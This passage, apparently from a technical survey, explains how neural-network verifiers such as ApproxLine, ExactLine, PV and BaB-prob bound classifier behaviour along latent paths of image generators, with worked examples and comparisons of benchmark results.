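x₃,₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, x₃,₂ = x₁ − 0.25x₂.

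It picks class 1 where x₃,₁ > x₃,₂. The goal is to prove that it does so along the whole path.

The first coordinate changes sign in the middle of the first segment, at (0, 2.5), and in the middle of the third, at (0, 4). Cutting there and applying ReLU gives six segments with the nodes

(1, 2), (0, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3.5), (0, 4), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

The first five segments have lengths between 0.5 and 1.12, while the last has length 3.54. Mirman and colleagues put the first five in one box, [0, 1] × [2, 4.5], and keep the last one exact. The program then stores four points instead of seven. Without the 1,000-node threshold, the heuristic would give the same result with p = 0.8 and k = 1.

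The box has centre (0.5, 3.25) and radii (0.5, 1.25). For x₃,₁, interval arithmetic gives a centre of 0.25 + 1.625 = 1.875 and a radius of 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875, so the range is 1 to 2.75. For x₃,₂, the centre is 0.5 − 0.8125 = −0.3125 and the radius is 0.5 + 0.3125 = 0.8125, so the range is −1.125 to 0.5. The lower bound on x₃,₁ is greater than the upper bound on x₃,₂, so the classifier assigns class 1 to every point in the box.

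The exact segment goes from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2). Its coordinates always add up to 5.5, so x₃,₁ stays at 2.75, while x₃,₂ rises from −0.125 to 3. The two scores are equal 92% of the way along, and after that the classifier picks class 2, so the property is false. The violation is real because the program kept this segment exact, and the violating points include the mirror image.

Although the box was good enough here, it did lose precision:

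| Quantity | Five exact segments | Box |
|---|---|---|
| x₃,₁ | 1.25 to 2.75 | 1 to 2.75 |
| x₃,₂ | −1 to 0.5 | −1.125 to 0.5 |
| x₃,₁ − x₃,₂, from the two output ranges | 0.75 to 3.75 | 0.5 to 3.875 |
| x₃,₁ − x₃,₂, computed as one score | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3.375 |

The last two rows differ because separate ranges for x₃,₁ and x₃,₂ lose the relationship between them. For the box, the worst case in the third row combines the smallest x₃,₁, at the corner (0, 2), with the largest x₃,₂, at the corner (1, 2), although no single image has both values. Substituting the formulas first gives x₃,₁ − x₃,₂ = −0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂, whose minimum over the box is 1. This also happens to be the true minimum, because the corner (1, 2) lies on the path. Merging the subtraction into the last affine layer is therefore worthwhile when a property compares two scores.

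### Starting precise and retrying

Suitable values of p and k depend on how many pieces the path has, which is unknown in advance. Mirman and colleagues start with values that usually work. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the program starts again with a larger p and a smaller k. Schedule A multiplies p by 1.5 each time and schedule B multiplies it by 3, up to a maximum of 1. Both multiply k by 0.95, down to a minimum of 5.

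| Attempt | Schedule A: p | Schedule A: k | Schedule B: p | Schedule B: k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 95 | 0.06 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 90 | 0.18 | 181 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 86 | 0.54 | 171 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 81 | 1 | 163 |
| 11 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 120 |

The starting values come from the paper's comparison of methods on faces (A) and its turning-head test (B), with k rounded. Once p reaches 1, only k changes, and the boxes grow slowly. All attempts share one time limit, so each failed attempt leaves less time for the next. The limit was 60 seconds per path in the comparison of methods.

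Many verifiers work in the opposite order, starting with a coarse approximation and refining it where it fails, as branch-and-bound does. Mirman and colleagues say that their runs hit the memory limit only occasionally and the time limit rarely, so the first, precise attempt usually succeeds, and a coarse attempt before it would only have added running time.

The best order also depends on the question. For a yes-or-no property, a coarse proof is as good as a precise one, so trying a quick coarse analysis first can save time if it has a fair chance of success. For a bound on attribute consistency, a coarse analysis always returns an interval, but a more precise one may return a narrower interval, so there is no obvious point to stop refining.

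If memory is the main limit and time is not, processing the path exactly in parts can also be a good alternative to relaxing it. Relaxation becomes necessary when the exact pieces would take too long to process even in parts. A program can also combine the two approaches by halving the path when it runs out of memory and trying each half with the same p and k.

### How relaxation loses a proof

The most serious problem is that boxes widen as they pass through layers. Suppose that, along a short segment, each of a neuron's n inputs changes by the same small amount, some up and some down. Most of these changes cancel in the neuron's weighted sum, but interval arithmetic computes the range as if none of them did. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the box's range for the neuron is on average √n times as wide as the true range.

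In the face networks, a neuron in the detector's second convolution has 256 inputs, and a neuron in the fully connected layer after it has 8,192. The factors are therefore 16 and about 90. They roughly multiply, so a box from just before that convolution may be more than 1,000 times too wide. If the detector's score actually changes by 0.0001 along the segment, the box may allow a change of more than 0.1. This is a rough estimate because trained weights are not random, but it explains why the heuristic relaxes the shortest segments first. A box from an early decoder layer needs to be even smaller because it passes through more layers.

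Merging adjacent affine layers avoids part of this widening with little extra computation. The decoder's last layer and the detector's first convolution have no ReLU between them, and neither do the detector's last two layers, so each pair is a single affine map. Multiplying the pair's matrices before applying interval arithmetic lets the changes cancel inside the product. The resulting bounds are never wider than those from two separate steps.

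The heuristic can also create large boxes from short segments, because it considers the length of each segment but not the distance the whole run spans. A hundred consecutive segments of length 0.01 can span a distance of 1, and their common box then includes many images far from the path. The limit t/k restricts the number of segments in a box but not the size of the box.

The heuristic also judges length relative to the chain, so it relaxes the shortest 2% of segments even if every segment is long. Its choice doesn't depend on how close the detector's score is to zero, so it may relax a segment near the decision boundary and keep another exact where the score is safely positive. One could instead quickly sample the score along the path first, then keep the stretches where it comes close to zero exact.

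### Telling a loose box from a real counterexample

When ApproxLine's final set does not fit inside Y, the property may still hold, depending on whether a segment or a box extends outside Y. A segment contains only outputs that the network produces, so a segment that extends outside Y proves a violation, apart from rounding errors. A box may extend outside Y only because it includes points that are not on the path.

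The example above shows the second case if the property requires x₃,₁ > 1.1. On the part of the path that went into the box, the true minimum of x₃,₁ is 1.25, but the box's lower bound is 1, which comes from the corner (0, 2). No code on the path produces this corner, so the box cannot prove the property even though it holds on this part of the path.

To investigate a failure, the analyst has to know which part of the path each item came from. The published pseudocode loses this information because it stores only a weight with each item and moves the boxes to the end of the list. Storing the first and last path positions with each item preserves it and adds almost no overhead. One interval is enough for a merged box because the segments it covers are adjacent. If the program also deletes segments from elsewhere on the path that lie inside the box, it has to add their intervals to the box's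 record.

With these records, the analyst can resolve each failing box in two steps:

1. Run the original decoder and detector on a few hundred codes from the box's interval. If the detector gives an unacceptable answer for any of them, that code is a counterexample.
2. If none fails, run the exact method on that interval alone, in parts if necessary. This either proves the property there or finds the violation that the samples missed.

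In the example, the exact method returns the minimum of 1.25, which settles the question. Smaller boxes would also work. The bad corner comes from the segment between (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), and boxing the segment's two halves separately raises the lower bound there to 1.125. On a piecewise-linear network, the procedure always reaches an answer in principle because every interval has finitely many exact pieces. It is much faster than a full exact analysis if only a few boxes fail.

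An upper bound below 1 on attribute consistency also proves that the detector's answer changes somewhere on the path, even if nobody has located the change. Mirman and colleagues report that every attribute they failed to verify in the turning-head test had a real violation.

Even a real violation may come from the decoder rather than the detector. Hanspal and Lomuscio use a decoder to turn each latent counterexample from their verifier into an image that a person can inspect. A user can do the same here by decoding the latent code at the failing path position and looking at the face. If "bald" switched off and the image shows hair, the detector is right and the decoder changed the person.

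### GenProve

Mirman and colleagues presented GenProve, the successor to ApproxLine, at the programming languages conference PLDI in June 2021. The abstract gives age and hair colour as examples of image changes, besides the head orientation and mustaches that the 2020 paper tested. They describe GenProve's guarantees in nearly the same words as ApproxLine's, saying that the verifier captures infinite non-convex sets of activation vectors, or distributions over them, and gives deterministic and probabilistic results. They also state that it scales to realistic networks. The abstract does not mention a new relaxation operator or heuristic, so it gives no reason to assume that GenProve's bounds are tighter than ApproxLine's on the same path.

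In 2023, Hanspal and Lomuscio described boxes around segments and the switch to probabilistic statements as two responses to the same problem, the cost of propagating a latent set through a useful decoder. They report that deterministic verification of this kind does not scale beyond small networks. The 2020 version ran deterministically on the face networks, which have nearly 100,000 neurons in total but only a few layers each. With a deeper decoder, the exact segments can split more often and the boxes can widen over more layers.

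## Bounding the share of the path that satisfies the property

In the previous section's example, the property was false because the classifier picks class 1 along most of the path but switches to class 2 just before the end. The probabilistic version of ApproxLine computes a lower and an upper bound on the share of the path that satisfies the property. When the property concerns a detector's answer, this share is the attribute consistency. The program propagates the same segments and boxes as before, but each one also has a weight.

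### How weights split and merge

An item's weight is the share of the path that it stands for. Mirman and colleagues start with a single segment of weight 1 and apply three rules:

- Cutting a segment divides its weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts.
- Putting a segment in its bounding box leaves its weight unchanged.
- Merging boxes adds their weights.

Applying a layer moves the points but doesn't change which part of the path they come from, so it leaves the weights alone.

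The first rule is correct only if the path positions are uniformly distributed along the segment. They are at the start, because α is uniform. They remain uniform within each piece because everything up to the current layer is affine there and so preserves proportions along the piece. If a whole piece collapses to one point, that point carries the piece's entire weight, which is not a problem.

In a box, this information is gone. The program keeps only the total weight, and that weight may lie anywhere inside the box.

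In the example, the chain of images (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2) has segments with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The second segment makes up only 6% of the chain's length but stands for 20% of the path, because the image changes slowly there. The program therefore has to carry the weights along from the start, as it can't recover them from the lengths of the segments. ReLU cuts the first and third segments in half, which gives six segments:

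| Segment after ReLU | Path positions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 |

The box around the first five gets their total weight of 0.6.

The weights must add up to 1 after every layer, and a check for this in the program is useful. The published pseudocode loops over the segments inside each new box and adds up their weights. If the relaxation step has already summed them, as the paper's text describes, this counts them twice, and the box in the example gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.6.

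For a non-uniform distribution over the path, an item's weight is the probability that a position falls within the item's range. With the density 6α(1 − α), which favours the middle of the path, the box would have weight 0.648 and the last segment 0.352. A program that stores each item's range can therefore compute the weights after the analysis, for any number of distributions, without running the networks again.

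### Following distributions instead of sets

The deterministic proof goes layer by layer, but statements about shares cannot be combined across layers in the same way. Suppose that 95% of the decoder's images on a path lie in some set Y, and that the detector is right on 95% of random images from Y. The path's images in Y may all fall in the 5% where the detector is wrong, so it could be wrong on 95% of the path.

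Mirman and colleagues therefore track whole probability distributions. The list of weighted items before a layer represents every distribution that one can produce by picking item j with probability λⱼ, its weight, and then drawing a point from that item. From a segment, the draw has to be uniform. From a box, it can follow any distribution inside the box. Soundness now means that the true distribution of the activations is always among those the list represents, and the proof again goes step by step:

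1. At the start, the list represents only the uniform distribution on the path, which is the true one.
2. Cutting a segment describes the same distribution in two parts.
3. A layer turns the uniform distribution on a piece into the uniform distribution on its image, and any distribution inside a box into some distribution inside the new box.
4. Relaxation only adds possibilities. The uniform distribution on a segment is one of the many distributions inside its bounding box, and a mixture of distributions from two boxes is a distribution inside their common box.

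Abstract interpretation is a general way to analyse programs by replacing the set of possible states with a larger one that is easier to handle. One form of probabilistic abstract interpretation does the same with sets of distributions, and Mirman and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to neural networks.

The term "probabilistic abstract interpretation" also refers to a different theory, which *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) applies to neural networks. This theory converts between the detailed and simplified descriptions with a Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, the matrix that gives least-squares solutions. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) adds two more kinds of simplified description. A least-squares approximation can be too high or too low,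 so on its own it gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

### The two bounds

Let D be the set of outputs that have the property. If μⱼ(D) is the probability that a point drawn from item j lies in D, the share of the path that satisfies the property is

λ₁μ₁(D) + λ₂μ₂(D) + … + λₖμₖ(D).

For a segment, μⱼ(D) is known exactly: it is the fraction of the segment's length inside D. For a box, it is 1 if the whole box lies in D and 0 if the box and D have no point in common. Otherwise it could be anything from 0 to 1. Taking the worst and the best case for every box gives

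lower bound = e + (weight of the boxes wholly inside D),

upper bound = e + (weight of the boxes that touch D),

where e is the total weight of the segment parts inside D. The bound width is then the weight of the undecided boxes, those that touch D without lying wholly inside it. Neither bound can be improved using the list alone, because an undecided box may have all its weight inside D or all of it outside.

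Mirman and colleagues loosely describe e as the probability of finding the output on one of the segments. That would include the parts of segments outside D. In the example, e would then equal 0.4 and seem to prove a share of 1, although the classifier misclassifies the mirror image. Their next sentence gives the correct procedure, which is to cut the segments where they cross the boundary of D and add up only the parts inside.

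In the example, D is the set of outputs with x₃,₁ > x₃,₂, where class 1 wins. The box lies wholly inside D and contributes 0.6 to both bounds. The last segment has weight 0.4 and is inside D for the first 92% of its length. A program that tests only whole segments would have to leave out its weight from the lower bound and include it in the upper bound, giving the interval from 0.6 to 1. Mirman and colleagues first derive the lower bound of 0.6 this way, then point out that cutting the segment does better:

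| Item | Weight | Contribution to both bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Segment, first 92% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Segment, last 8% | 0.032 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.968 |

The lower and upper bounds are both 0.968, so the share is known exactly even though more than half the path was propagated through the last layer as a box. This proves that class 1 has the highest score on at least 95% of the path. The interval from 0.6 to 1 is too wide to prove this.

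Relaxation loosens the bounds only when it leaves a box undecided, and the gap between them then grows by the box's full weight. Take the property x₃,₁ > 1.1, which fails at the box's corner (0, 2). The last segment satisfies the property everywhere, but the box is undecided, so the bounds are 0.4 and 1. The corner is in the box only because the first of the five segments reaches down to x₂ = 2. Keeping that segment exact, which has a weight of 0.1, raises the lower edge of the remaining box to x₂ = 2.5. Then x₃,₁ is at least 1.25 in the box, and both bounds become 1.

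One way to narrow an interval that is too wide is to run the exact method on the part of the path represented by the undecided box with the largest weight. The relaxation heuristic picks segments that are short in activation space, but the bound width depends on how much of the latent path they represent, and a short segment may have a large weight. This mismatch is often harmless because the box around a short segment is small and therefore likely to lie entirely on one side of the boundary.

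When D requires several inequalities at once, testing each one separately can classify a box as touching D when it does not. The upper bound is then still valid but higher than necessary. For example, the unit square contains points with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.6 and points with x₂ ≥ 0.6, but none with both, because x₁ would have to be at least 1.2. This problem doesn't arise for a single attribute, which needs only one inequality.

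Rounding also matters. Adding 100,000 weights one after another in single precision can give an error of up to 0.006, which is larger than many of the widths one would want to report. In double precision the error is at most about 10⁻¹¹, so there is little reason to use lower precision for the weights.

### Sampling and its confidence intervals

Mirman and colleagues compare ApproxLine with sampling, which decodes random positions on the path and counts how often the detector is correct. They use Clopper-Pearson intervals at 99.99% confidence to bound the share of the path on which the detector is correct. If it is correct on k of n samples, the lower end of the interval is the share at which the probability of k or more correct answers would be 0.00005. The upper end is the share at which the probability of k or fewer correct answers would be 0.00005.

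The number of samples depends heavily on the true share. If every sample passes, the upper end is 1 and the lower end is the s for which sⁿ = 0.00005. A width of 0.002 then takes

n = ln(0.00005) / ln(0.998) ≈ 4,947

samples. If the share s is well away from 0 and 1, the width w is close to that of the usual normal approximation, so

n ≈ 4 · 3.89² · s(1 − s) / w².

| True share | Width 0.01 | Width 0.002 | Width 0.0002 |
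|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every sample passes) | 990 | 4,900 | 50,000 |
| 0.97 | 18,000 | 440,000 | 44 million |
| 0.5 | 150,000 | 3.8 million | 380 million |

In the last two rows, an interval ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many samples. Mirman and colleagues report bounds of 0.83522 and 0.83528 on the mustache path, and sampling would need about 2.3 billion images to produce an interval that narrow.

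The sampling procedure has a target interval width of 0.002, chosen to match ApproxLine's best result, and runs in two rounds. The first round draws samples until the interval is narrow enough. The second discards that interval and draws a fresh set of samples of the same size. It is necessary because the 99.99% confidence level applies to a sample size fixed in advance. If a program repeatedly checks the interval and stops once it is narrow enough, the sample size depends on the data, and the stated confidence may no longer hold.

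Even when everything is done properly, the confidence level describes the procedure and not a particular interval. Over many repetitions of the experiment, at most one interval in 10,000 would miss the true share, but we couldn't tell which one. ApproxLine's bounds always contain the true share, provided the program is correct and rounding is under control. The difference hardly matters for a single interval. But 40 attributes on 100 paths give 4,000 intervals, and at 99.99% confidence each, up to 0.4 of them are expected to be wrong. Having 99.99% confidence that all 4,000 are correct takes roughly twice as many samples per interval, which is a fairly modest increase.

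Sampling cannot prove the strict property, that the answer never changes, however many samples are drawn. If the answer changed on 0.01% of the path, there would still be a 61% chance that 4,947 samples in a row would all pass.

Weaker claims can require few samples. If 180 samples all pass, we can say with 99.99% confidence that at least 95% of the path passes. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of neurons or input dimensions, although each sample takes longer to compute in a larger network. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) note in *BaB-prob* that sampling also works for arbitrary networks, including those with attention or tanh layers, which ExactLine can't partition. Sampling also runs the deployed network itself, so the results include the effects of rounding errors.

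Sampling therefore seems the better choice when a moderately wide interval and a small chance of error are acceptable, or when the network has layers that bend segments into curves. ApproxLine is worth the extra work when someone needs a very narrow interval around a share like 0.97 or a proof for the whole path.

### What a single linear bound can prove

Older probabilistic verifiers also offer guarantees, but the double exposure described in the first section affects them. PROVEN computes a linear function that never exceeds the network's score and measures how often this function is positive. Mirman and colleagues argue that on a generated path, PROVEN's lower bound on the share that satisfies the property would be 0.

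That is slightly too pessimistic. Every convex relaxation must include the average of the two end images at α = 0.5. If the detector's score for this image is zero or negative, the linear lower bound can't be positive at the midpoint, but it can be positive on one side of it, so the method may prove a share of up to one half. In the two-pixel example, one valid choice of linear bounds gives g ≥ 0.25 − α, which proves the property on the first quarter of the path. The true share is 1, so the conclusion that such bounds are of little use here still holds.

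### Verifiers for regions

More recent methods avoid the problem by dividing the input region, and most of them bound the probability much as ApproxLine does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm called PV, which divides the input region into boxes and bounds the network's output on each with an ordinary verifier. If the output bounds prove that a whole box satisfies the property, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If they prove that the whole box violates it, PV subtracts that probability from the upper bound. PV splits the remaining boxes, starting with the most probable. Both probability bounds are valid at every step, so a user can stop at any time.

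The bounds also provably converge to the true probability, provided that the score has zero probability of being exactly zero. On a robustness benchmark for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, PV took 21 seconds on average. SpaceScanner, an earlier method with guarantees, took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware.

PV's boxes are sets of inputs, while ApproxLine's are sets of activations inside the network. One could run PV on a latent path by making α the only input, and its boxes would then be intervals of α. None of the paper's benchmarks includes an image generator, so it is unknown how many intervals a decoder would require.

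The dimension most affects the number of boxes. Suppose the boxes are small enough for the verifier to decide every one that doesn't cross the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs. On a line, this boundary consists of separate points, so halving the length of the intervals around them halves the undecided weight and leaves the number of undecided intervals about the same. In d dimensions, the boundary is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so halving the side of the boxes multiplies the number of undecided ones by 2^(d−1). Halving the bound width therefore takes 16 times as many boxes with five inputs and 256 times as many with nine.

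Published widths fit this pattern. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples near the boundary to decide where to cut, which leaves large boxes elsewhere. For normally distributed inputs, its bound widths were between 0.015 and 0.076 on nine ACAS Xu networks, and between 0.08 and 0.65 on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. These networks have 300 neurons or fewer, which is tiny compared with a face decoder. The program stopped refining ACAS Xu boxes at a probability of 10⁻⁵, so even the narrowest of these intervals left more than 1,500 boxes undecided. On a path where the answer changes five times, the same limit would leave at most about ten undecided intervals and a width of 0.0001. The rocket controller's limit was a much coarser 10⁻³, so the comparison is not quite fair to it.

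Wang and Tsiotras split on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, as many deterministic verifiers do, instead of cutting the input region. This works better for images. On a benchmark with 3,072 inputs, their method settled up to 57% of the cases within two minutes, while PV settled only 7%. On ACAS Xu, their method settled 48% and PV settled 92%. Input dimension doesn't fully explain the difference, because their method also did better on some control networks with two to five inputs.

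BaB-prob is sound and complete in theory, but each case requires the probability of a region with many flat sides, which is slow to compute exactly in high dimensions. The experiments estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificates hold only with a stated confidence, nearly always above 99.99%. On a path, the exact computation would be easy because each linear constraint on α cuts off one end of the line, leaving an interval whose probability under the uniform distribution is its length.

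*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that the input distribution itself may be uncertain. In the theory it uses, the total weight of the sets inside a target is the target's "belief", and the total weight of the sets that touch it is its "plausibility". With boxes alone, these are exactly ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds. The method also allows each weight to be a range. It has no implementation yet, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, partly because it must track how uncertain inputs depend on each other.

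With only one input there is no such dependence to track, and ranges for the weights are easy to use. In the six-segment example, the classifier fails only where α is above 0.968. If data on real head angles showed that between 1% and 5% of heads fall in that stretch, between 95% and 99% of heads would be classified correctly, regardless of the distribution elsewhere on the path.

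## How the methods compare in tests

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the first tests of exact line analysis in 2019. They used no image generator, but drew lines between ordinary inputs, such as two aircraft encounters or a black image and a photograph, and compared the exact partition with sampling. Tests on latent paths followed in 2020 and 2023, and the yearly verification competition now includes networks that contain a generator. None of these tests compares all the methods on the same paths, so a ranking has to combine results from different networks, time limits and scoring rules.

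### The advice that sampling missed

The ACAS Xu network advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its inputs include the intruder's distance and bearing. Changing only one of these gives a straight line in the input space, even though changing the bearing moves the intruder along an arc around the aircraft.

On a line of head-on encounters, the exact partition revealed the band of "strong left" advice mentioned earlier, which sampling had missed. Sotoudeh and Thakur then computed many such lines and combined them into one map. The map showed more patches of strong turns among weak ones, and an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn, toward the intruder. The sampled map did not show most of these features.

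A denser sample would have found the band, but the density needed isn't known in advance. Evenly spaced samples can miss any band narrower than their spacing, and 100 random samples have a 37% chance of missing a band that covers 1% of the line. The exact partition leaves no gaps along a line, but a map made of lines still has gaps between them. The combined map is therefore also a sample, though a much better one than a set of points.

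Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested running ExactLine as a quick search for counterexamples before a slower verifier that covers whole regions. ACAS Xu now has less need for this. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, which have five input dimensions. SobolBox, a tool that samples points and then refines the most extreme ones, settled 161 and received one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Partitioning a line is still useful for finding the exact distances at which the network's advice changes.

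### Integrated gradients

The second test concerns a method for explaining a network's prediction. Integrated gradients assign each pixel a share of the credit for a score F(x), compared with the score of a baseline image x′, which is often black. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

A pixel's attribution is the change in the pixel multiplied by the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the image. The attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′).

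Before ExactLine, users approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. The gradient is constant on each piece of the exact partition, so the exact integral is the sum of each piece's gradient times its length.

A network with one pixel shows the difference. Let F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), with baseline 0 and image 1. The gradient is 0 on the first half of the line and 2 on the second, so the exact attribution is 1. Now divide the line into five equal steps:

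- The left sum, the usual method, takes the gradient at the start of each step (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and gives 0.8.
- The right sum takes it at the end of each step and gives 1.2.
- The trapezoidal rule averages the two and gives 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact attributions for the CIFAR-10 test images on three networks, using a black baseline, and compared them with left-sum approximations. The approximations used the recommended number of samples, which is enough for the attributions to add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′) and in practice is between 20 and 1,000. Their average relative errors were 24.95% for convsmall, 24.05% for convmedium and 45.34% for convbig.

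The recommended check probably misses these errors because it tests only the sum. If one pixel's attribution is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the total is still correct.

In a second experiment, they increased the number of samples until the error fell below 5%. Some sample sizes gave a good result by luck (5 samples might work where 4 and 6 did not), so the error also had to stay below 5% for up to five more samples. The average numbers needed were:

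| Network | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| convsmall | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| convmedium | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| convbig | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they are somewhat too low. The trapezoidal rule usually needed fewer samples than the other two methods, but it did worse than both for some images in every network.

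Sampling is the practical way to average gradients along the path, because a few hundred gradients are enough where the exact calculation needs thousands. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend using the exact calculation where it is fast, and otherwise running it on a test set to find out how many samples the approximation needs. Sampling works for averages because missing a narrow piece of the path barely changes the result, but when checking a safety claim, the missed piece can contain the only violation.

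### Faces: the 2020 comparison

Mirman and colleagues chose 100 random pairs of CelebA photographs, with each pair showing the same celebrity and having matching attribute labels. They connected the 32-entry codes of each pair with a straight path. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. Each method had to bound the average attribute consistency within 60 seconds on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

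| Method | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine | p = 0.02, k = 100 | average width below 0.002 in under 30 seconds |
| Exact analysis | ApproxLine with p = 0 | often ran out of memory |
| Sampling | 99.99% confidence, target width 0.002 | often ran out of time |
| HZono | one convex set for the whole path | fastest, but proved nothing |

HZono is a convex method that combines boxes with zonotopes. On average, sampling and exact analysis took about as long as ApproxLine but gave much wider bounds.

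Those widths depend on how the comparison scores failures. A method that ran out of time or memory received the bounds 0 and 1, which have a width of 1. If a method fails on a fraction f of the pairs and has an average width of w on the others, its reported width is

f + (1 − f)·w.

For exact analysis, w is zero apart from rounding, so its reported width equals its failure rate. ApproxLine's average width was below 0.002. A single failure among 100 pairs would have added 0.01 to that average, so ApproxLine must have succeeded on every pair.

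The rule is harsh on sampling, because a run that reaches the time limit has still produced informative samples. If the tester fixes the number of samples at 100,000 in advance and the true share is 0.97, a 99.99% interval is about 0.004 wide, which misses the target of 0.002 but is far narrower than 1. Mirman and colleagues write that ApproxLine scales to much larger networks than "even sampling", but their test supports this only when the user needs a width of 0.002 within a minute.

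The result for exact analysis also depends on the setup. Processing each path in parts, as described earlier, might have allowed many of the failed runs to finish, although some would then have run out of time.

HZono encloses the whole path in one convex set, so it can prove that an attribute is present everywhere or absent everywhere on the path, but not that it is present on 90% of it. Splitting the path into short segments first would have allowed partial results. The test therefore confirms the problem with convex sets on long, unsplit paths, but provides little evidence about convex methods that split their input.

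### Digits: when the exact method fits in memory

Mirman and colleagues adapted the networks to MNIST digits because more precise convex methods needed too much memory for the face networks. The codes now had 50 entries, and "attribute i" meant that the image showed the digit i. The team again tested 100 pairs, using Zonotope, DeepZono (a zonotope method with a tighter treatment of ReLU), exact analysis, and ApproxLine with p = 0.95 and k = 25.

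No method ran out of time. Zonotope and DeepZono were fast but not precise enough to prove anything. Exact analysis succeeded throughout and took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

The paper gives two different sizes for these networks. Its main text lists 74,128 neurons for the decoder and 23,820 for the detector, while its appendix lists 14,512 and 4,804. The appendix is more likely to be right, because its numbers match the layers it describes:

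- decoder: 400 + 1,568 + 12,544 = 14,512
- detector: 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804

The main text gives the digit decoder the same size as the face decoder, which suggests a copying mistake. If the appendix is correct, the digit networks together are about a fifth of the size of the face networks, which would help explain why exact analysis no longer ran out of memory.

For networks of this size, relaxation cuts the running time by a little over half. This matters more when checking thousands of paths than when producing a single certificate, for which it is better to wait for the exact answer.

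### Turning heads and adding a mustache

Mirman and colleagues also used ApproxLine to compare four autoencoders on the turning head. Two were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to reconstruct images from codes that roughly follow a normal distribution. The other two were CycleAEs, which adapt a GAN method for translating between two kinds of data. Each type had one model with 32-entry codes and one with 64-entry codes, and all four were trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

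For the worst of the four models, the deterministic version proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay correct along the whole path. CycleAE with 64 entries did best. The probabilistic version then computed lower and upper bounds on the average share of the path where the attribute is correct. Each pair of bounds was less than 0.000003 apart and took 30 to 50 seconds to compute.

These extremely tight bounds all concern one photograph and its mirror image. They show which model did best on that face, but another face might reverse the order, so they can't show which model is better at rotating heads in general. That comparison would need many faces, even if the bounds on each were much wider.

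The mustache test also used a single photograph, with the 32-entry CycleAE. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", keep their correct value along the whole path. The other ten include "no beard", whose share lies between the earlier bounds of 0.83522 and 0.83528, and the mustache attribute, which the test leaves out because it is supposed to change.

### GCert's tests in 2023

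Yuan and colleagues tested their framework GCert, which finds a latent direction for each kind of change, together with three existing verifiers. They also compared GCert's pixel ranges with those of DeepG, the method for rotations and other changes that have a formula. On 100 MNIST digits, the average range had these widths, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Change | DeepG | GCert |
|---|---|---|
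| Rotation by up to 30° either way | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| Shift by up to 4 pixels | 0.144 | 0.087 |

GCert's ranges are about 40% narrower than DeepG's in the paper's results section, but "around 60% tighter" in its introduction. Both figures may describe the same data, since DeepG's ranges are 60% to 66% wider than GCert's. GCert took about 0.2 seconds per image and DeepG more than 2 seconds, but GCert ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on ordinary processors. The widths aren't quite comparable either, since GCert's ranges cover the generator's own versions of the digits.

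**Exact certificates for digits.** Yuan and colleagues combined GCert with ExactLine and measured how far they could change a digit before the classifier's answer changed. The table gives averages over 100 test images.

| Classifier | Time per image | Rotation | Shift | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 0.98 s | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 1.76 s | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% |
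| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 3.86 s | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% |
| the same, trained on altered digits too | 3.85 s | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% |

An exact partition suits this question well because the tolerance is simply the first point where the predicted class changes, so there is no need to test a series of ranges. Yuan and colleagues conclude that convolution, depth and training on altered digits all make a classifier more robust. The table fits that conclusion, but each row describes a single network, so differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern.

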